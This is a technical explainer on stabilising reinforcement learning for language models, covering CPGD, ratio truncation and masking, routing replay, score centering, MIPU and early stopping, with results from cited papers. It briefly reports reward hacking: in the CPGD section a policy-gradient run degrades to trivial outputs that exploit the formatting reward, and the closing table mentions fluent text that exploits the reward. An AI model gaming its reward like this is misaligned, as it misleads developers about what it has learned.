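PPO's clip limits the update from each token, except when the token has a negative advantage and a ratio above the clipping range. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this gap matters. They trained QwenVL2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 15,616 mathematics problems with pictures. They compared ten methods, all with the same settings and no penalty for diverging from the base model.

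GRPO collapsed partway through training, as did two related methods, RLOO and REINFORCE++. GRPO also collapsed without clipping. Two changes kept GRPO stable: dual clipping, which capped the probability ratio at 3 for negative advantages, and a penalty on moving away from the policy that generated the batch.

CPGD, the method that the paper proposes, closes the gap differently. It replaces r × A in PPO's objective with log r × A. The gradient of r is r × ∇ log p, while the gradient of log r is just ∇ log p, so the ratio no longer multiplies the update. For a token with a ratio of 50 and an advantage of −1, the three objectives give:

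| Objective | Weight on the token's gradient |
|---|---|
| PPO's one-sided clip | −50 |
| Dual clip at 3 | 0 |
| CPGD, before its penalty | −1 |

Dual clipping removes the danger by leaving the token out of the update. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may then learn too little from bad responses. CPGD still lowers the token's probability, but with an update of ordinary size.

CPGD also includes the penalty on movement. For one token, the gradient of this penalty is (r − 1) × ∇ log p, which lowers the token's probability if it has risen since generation and raises it if it has fallen. Because the pull grows with r, CPGD caps r − 1. The cap has to apply to the gradient, not to the KL estimate, r − 1 − log r. With r capped inside the estimate, only −log r would still depend on the parameters, and reducing the penalty would push the ratio even higher.

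The plain policy gradient, which has neither a ratio nor a clip, avoided the breakdown but did not produce a useful model. Its responses shrank to trivial outputs that exploited the reward for correct formatting, such as little more than the marker that opens the reasoning section. The scores below come from runs half as long as those in the stability test. The first column averages scores on six benchmarks, each relative to the base model, and MMK12 is the benchmark closest to the training data.

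| Method | Average, base model = 1 | MMK12 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| GRPO | 1.06 | 65.1 | 18.5 |
| Policy gradient | 0.89 | 65.9 | 8.0 |
| Policy gradient with movement penalty | 0.86 | 67.3 | 7.5 |
| Policy gradient with clip | 1.11 | 66.2 | 20.8 |
| CPGD (both) | 1.11 | 65.3 | 21.4 |

The clip accounted for the difference, although it affected only about 1% of the ratios. The movement penalty stabilised GRPO but added no measurable benefit here once the clip was in place. Each method has only one score, so CPGD's lead over GRPO could be partly due to chance.

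These update limits have no effect when the policy is updated once per batch and the generating and training programs compute the same token probabilities. They also do not cap the policy's total distance from the base model.

### Truncating and masking the mismatch

When the two programs disagree, the training software can multiply each token's gradient by k, the training program's probability divided by the generating program's at the same weights. Truncation caps k, which can be enormous, while masking gives a token no weight if k falls outside a chosen interval. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared both, with a cap of 2 and an interval from 0.5 to 5:

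| Ratio k | Exact weight | Truncated | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The first row matches the bad tokens in *LongCat-Next*, which even the exact weight nearly removes.

Software can apply the same rules to a whole response by multiplying its tokens' ratios together. The product also accounts for differences in the preceding text, but it soon leaves any fixed interval as the number of tokens grows. If each of 300 tokens has a ratio of 1.003, the product is 2.46, and a rule that accepts only values from 0.5 to 2 discards the response.

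GSPO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this growth by clipping the geometric mean of the token ratios. Its ratio compares the current policy with the older one, so it limits policy movement but does not correct the numerical gap. The comparison used limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. Because these apply to a per-token average, the upper limit lets the probability of a whole 300-token response rise by about 13%.

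#### A comparison with choices fixed in advance

The researchers trained three mixture-of-experts models on the GSM8K mathematics problems for 87 updates, with three seeds per method. Before the runs, they decided to judge each comparison by accuracy on held-out problems at the final checkpoint. They also ruled out tuning the training recipe for individual methods. The accuracies below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the gradient norms come from the first model.

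| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Peak gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% | 2.5 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% | 69.5 |
| Truncated token ratio | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% | 3.6 |
| Masked token ratio | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% | 2.8 |
| Masked responses | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% | 0.6 |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% | – |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% | 3.0 |

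The last row is the paper's own method, which varies the cap with the training program's probability p for the token:

weight = min( k, 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p) )

The calibrated cap is based on log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the training program's log-odds are higher by 1, k is about 2.5 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 applies to the first token but not the second, although the programs disagree equally about both. The calibrated cap is 3.07 for the first token and 1.023 for the second, so it treats the two alike. For nearly certain tokens, the software replaces 1 − p with 0.005, because rounding in the stored probabilities would otherwise affect the cap. Without this adjustment, accuracy on the first model was only 29.0%.

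The uncorrected run had a lower peak gradient norm than the runs with masked token ratios or the calibrated cap, but it learned less, so a lower norm did not mean a better method. The uncorrected run did not collapse within its 87 updates. The table therefore ranks the methods by accuracy in short runs and provides little evidence about which would prevent a later collapse.

The calibrated cap had a tuning advantage even though the researchers fixed their choices beforehand. They selected its setting of 2.3 from three values they had listed in advance and tested on Qwen1.5-MoE, while the competing methods used their default settings. Every other positive value they tried on that model gave between 32.5% and 34.1%, slightly below the masked token ratio. The calibrated cap also came first on the other two models with the setting unchanged, but its leads of 0.4 and 0.7 points were about as large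 as the variation between seeds.

Badly chosen limits did far more harm than having none. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE to 8.9%, below the 28.9% the model scored before training. Raising the weights of tokens with small ratios, on top of the calibrated cap, reduced accuracy to 6.0%.

The token-level corrections changed computing time per update by −0.5% to +3.5%. Masking whole responses took 18% longer, partly because the models trained this way wrote longer answers.

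### Replaying the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the generating program and the training program can send the same token to different experts, and ratio corrections do not prevent this. Routing replay, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2025, records which experts the generating program selects and makes the training program use the same ones.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measured how often the training and inference programs select different experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which picks four experts at each of 24 layers, the two programs chose different sets at an average of 3.7 layers per position. They agreed at every layer in only 8% of positions.

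| Model and positions | Log-probabilities more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|
| Comparable model without experts | 0.003% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, same experts at every layer | 4.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, different experts at one or more layers | 10.4% |

Gaps tend to be larger where the selected experts differ, but large gaps were still far more common than in the ordinary model even where all 24 selections matched. Different selections earlier in the text may explain some of this, because their effects carry forward. The measurement only sorted positions by the selections that had occurred, so it can't show how much of the gap replay would remove.

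Replay requires the software to store and transfer the selections, 96 expert numbers per token for this model. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, replay did not improve the runs with one update per batch.

### Removing the pull towards the generator

Supervised fine-tuning works well on text from an entirely different model, yet reinforcement learning can fail over rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by splitting the average update at one position into two parts:

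average of A × s = (average A) × (average s) + covariance of A and s

Here s is ∇ log p for the sampled token, and all averages use the generating program's probabilities. The covariance contains the information about which tokens led to better results. The other part should be zero because s averages to zero when the two programs agree.

Suppose the training program gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the generating program gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and every response has an advantage of 1. The reward favors neither token, so training should leave their probabilities unchanged. With respect to A's logit, s is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The average of s over generated tokens is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training makes A more likely.

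The new weights then go to the generator, which overstates A again, and the push repeats. Marek and Ryabinin call this push "drift", but it is a bias in the update, not the distance from the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the source of the text stays fixed, so the model can converge once it matches that source.

Score centering subtracts the average of s before applying the advantage. In the example, A's value becomes 0.4 and B's −0.6, and their average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, does not achieve this because it centres the advantages over whole responses. A position that usually leads to a correct answer still has a positive average advantage.

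An exact calculation needs the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a batch of 1,024 responses with 32,000 tokens each, storing these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the training program. This approximation worked as well as the full calculation in all their tests and took at most 1% more time than the other methods.

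#### Tests with a deliberately inaccurate generator

Marek and Ryabinin exaggerated the mismatch to make failures appear within a few hundred steps. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics while reducing the generator's precision. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even the uncorrected policy gradient stayed stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also stored the generator's memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated ratios reached 51%. At the harshest setting, which used integers, score centering reached 30%, truncated ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

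In tests on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with fixed noise added to the generator's weights, the amount of mismatch seemed to determine when a run failed. Training with truncated ratios survived the smallest noise level but collapsed at about step 180 under the middle one and step 40 under the largest. Marek and Ryabinin infer that milder mismatch could destabilise much longer runs, which is plausible, but they did not train long enough to test it.

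Because the correction removes only the unwanted push, its success is good evidence that the push caused these collapses. It does not fix every problem a poor generator causes, because the covariance still uses the generator's probabilities, which matters when the generator has old weights. When the generator received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncated or masked ratios. PPO did not collapse under this delay, but it did when the generator had low precision or noisy weights, as expected of a clip designed for policy movement.

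Li and colleagues, who separated policy lag from numerical error, found a feedback loop under score centering. In all six of their fits, the extra distance the weights moved compared with importance sampling grew faster than the learning rate times the number of steps. If the remaining bias were constant, the distance would grow in proportion to that product. By step 20, the average lag was −0.66 for tokens with negative advantages and −0.37 for those with positive ones, while under importance sampling the two lags were similar. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) directly discourages such lag by adding a token-level KL penalty towards the policy that generated the data.

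### Rejecting updates after the fact

An update can also improve the model when the training program runs it but not when the generating program does, and users normally get the generating program's version. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, therefore test each update before keeping it. Their method, MIPU, saves the weights and optimiser state, computes an update using truncated ratios, and copies the new weights to the generating program, which then answers a batch of validation problems. If the update fails this test, MIPU restores the saved state in both programs.

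The goal is a better deployed model, but the test does not measure improvement directly. It estimates how the new weights perform in the generating program relative to the training program:

T = − average of ρ × A

A is the advantage of a validation response within its group, and ρ is the geometric mean, over the response's tokens, of the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. Suppose a correct response has A = 1 and ρ = 1.02, and an incorrect one has A = −1 and ρ = 0.99. T is then −(1.02 − 0.99)/2, or −0.015. The training program gives the correct response a higher probability than the generating program does, which suggests that part of the gain will not reach the deployed model. MIPU rejects the update if T is too far below zero.

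If an update harms both programs equally, every ρ is 1 and T is zero, so the update passes. The test therefore guards against one cause of bad updates, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee steady improvement.

MIPU was tested on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using an 8-bit generator. Of the four methods compared, only MIPU avoided a later decline in both models. A decaying learning rate, which had stabilised runs in *Beyond Precision*, did not prevent a decline here. On the larger model, MIPU averaged 66.7% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.7% for the decaying learning rate and 64.4% for GRPO.

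Rejecting updates also slows training, which could by itself delay a collapse. To check this, Liang and colleagues compared a version of the method without truncated ratios with a control that rejected updates at random. The control rejected 67.0% of its updates and still collapsed, while the version that used the method's test to select which updates to reject rejected 53.5% and remained stable. This is strong evidence that stability depends on which updates the method rejects. But the stable run's average score was only 62.8%, lower than that of ordinary GRPO, because most of the proposed updates were poor without truncated ratios.

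The method takes a lot of computation. Every step requires an extra batch of validation responses, and at a rejection rate of 53.5%, the software computes more than two updates for each one it keeps.

### Stopping a batch and stopping a run

One form of early stopping in reinforcement learning ends the passes over a single batch. After each pass, the software estimates the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the batch, and it moves on to fresh data once the estimate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.02 nats per token and estimates of 0.004, 0.013 and 0.027 after successive passes, it stops after the third. The policy then remains past the limit unless the software also undoes that pass. The output-layer gradient test of Miao and colleagues avoids this by discarding a suspicious update before applying it.

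This rule has no effect on a run that takes only one update per batch, because there is no second pass to cancel. It can also fail to stop a run that is getting worse. In the zero-mismatch study, the logged KL stayed flat for hundreds of steps while the reward fell. Like PPO's clip, the rule does not limit the total distance from the base model.

The other form of early stopping ends the whole run when results on held-out problems stop improving, and restores the best saved checkpoint. For example, if six evaluations give 40%, 46%, 49%, 48%, 47% and 44%, and the rule allows three evaluations without a new best, the run stops at the sixth evaluation and the developer keeps the third checkpoint. The developer has to store checkpoints, run the evaluations and discard the training done after the best checkpoint.

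Stopping after a short wait can end a run before it improves; the slow run in *Beyond Precision* surged only around step 1,500. Evaluation noise also makes it harder to decide when to stop. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the drop from 49% to 47% in the example could be chance. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would overstate the true accuracy by about 3.4 points on average. A separate test set gives a less biased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy.

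The held-out problems also have to cover the abilities the developer wants to keep. In the CPGD experiment, the policy gradient with a movement penalty scored 67.3 on MMK12, higher than CPGD, but its OlympiadBench score fell from 20.2 to 7.5. A stopping rule based only on MMK12 would have favoured the damaged model.

Some of the trials suggest that stopping a run before it collapses preserves much of its improvement. GRPO scored above the base model in the shorter CPGD runs, although it collapsed in the longer ones. In the MIPU experiments, ordinary GRPO reached a competitive score before it declined. Liu and colleagues accept that early stopping can partly mitigate collapse but say the instability remains, so the run can't safely continue. None of these trials compared stopping rules, so they don't show when to stop or how large a KL to allow.

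Returning to a checkpoint restores the model but does not remove the cause of the decline, so the run may fail again if the developer resumes with the same settings. The random-rejection control, for example, restored earlier weights hundreds of times and still collapsed.

### Which failure each safeguard addresses

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm clipping | a single oversized step | a wrong direction or a small, persistent bias |
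| PPO's clip | too much movement on one batch | high ratios with negative advantages |
| Dual clip, or CPGD's log-ratio | exploding gradients from those high ratios | bias from mismatched text |
| Truncated or masked token ratios | numerical gaps on individual tokens | differences in the surrounding text |
| Masked responses | mismatch that builds up over a response | very little data when responses are long |
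| Routing replay | different experts in the two programs | other rounding differences |
| Score centering | a repeated push towards the generator | errors from old generator weights |
| Update acceptance (MIPU) | gains that do not reach the deployed model | updates that harm both programs |
| KL limit within a batch | overuse of one batch | slow drift across batches |
| Stopping the run and restoring a checkpoint | further loss after results peak | the cause of the decline |
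| Lower or decaying learning rate | updates that enlarge the mismatch | slower learning |
| KL penalty towards the base model | text that the base model would rarely write | fluent text that exploits the reward |

A faulty reward can produce bad outputs despite any of the update limits in the table. In the GPT-2 run with the reversed reward, the updates correctly followed that reward, so smaller steps would have led to the same explicit text more slowly, and less biased steps would have led to it more reliably. Held-out prompts would have exposed the problem only if people, or a scorer without the same coding error, had judged the responses.
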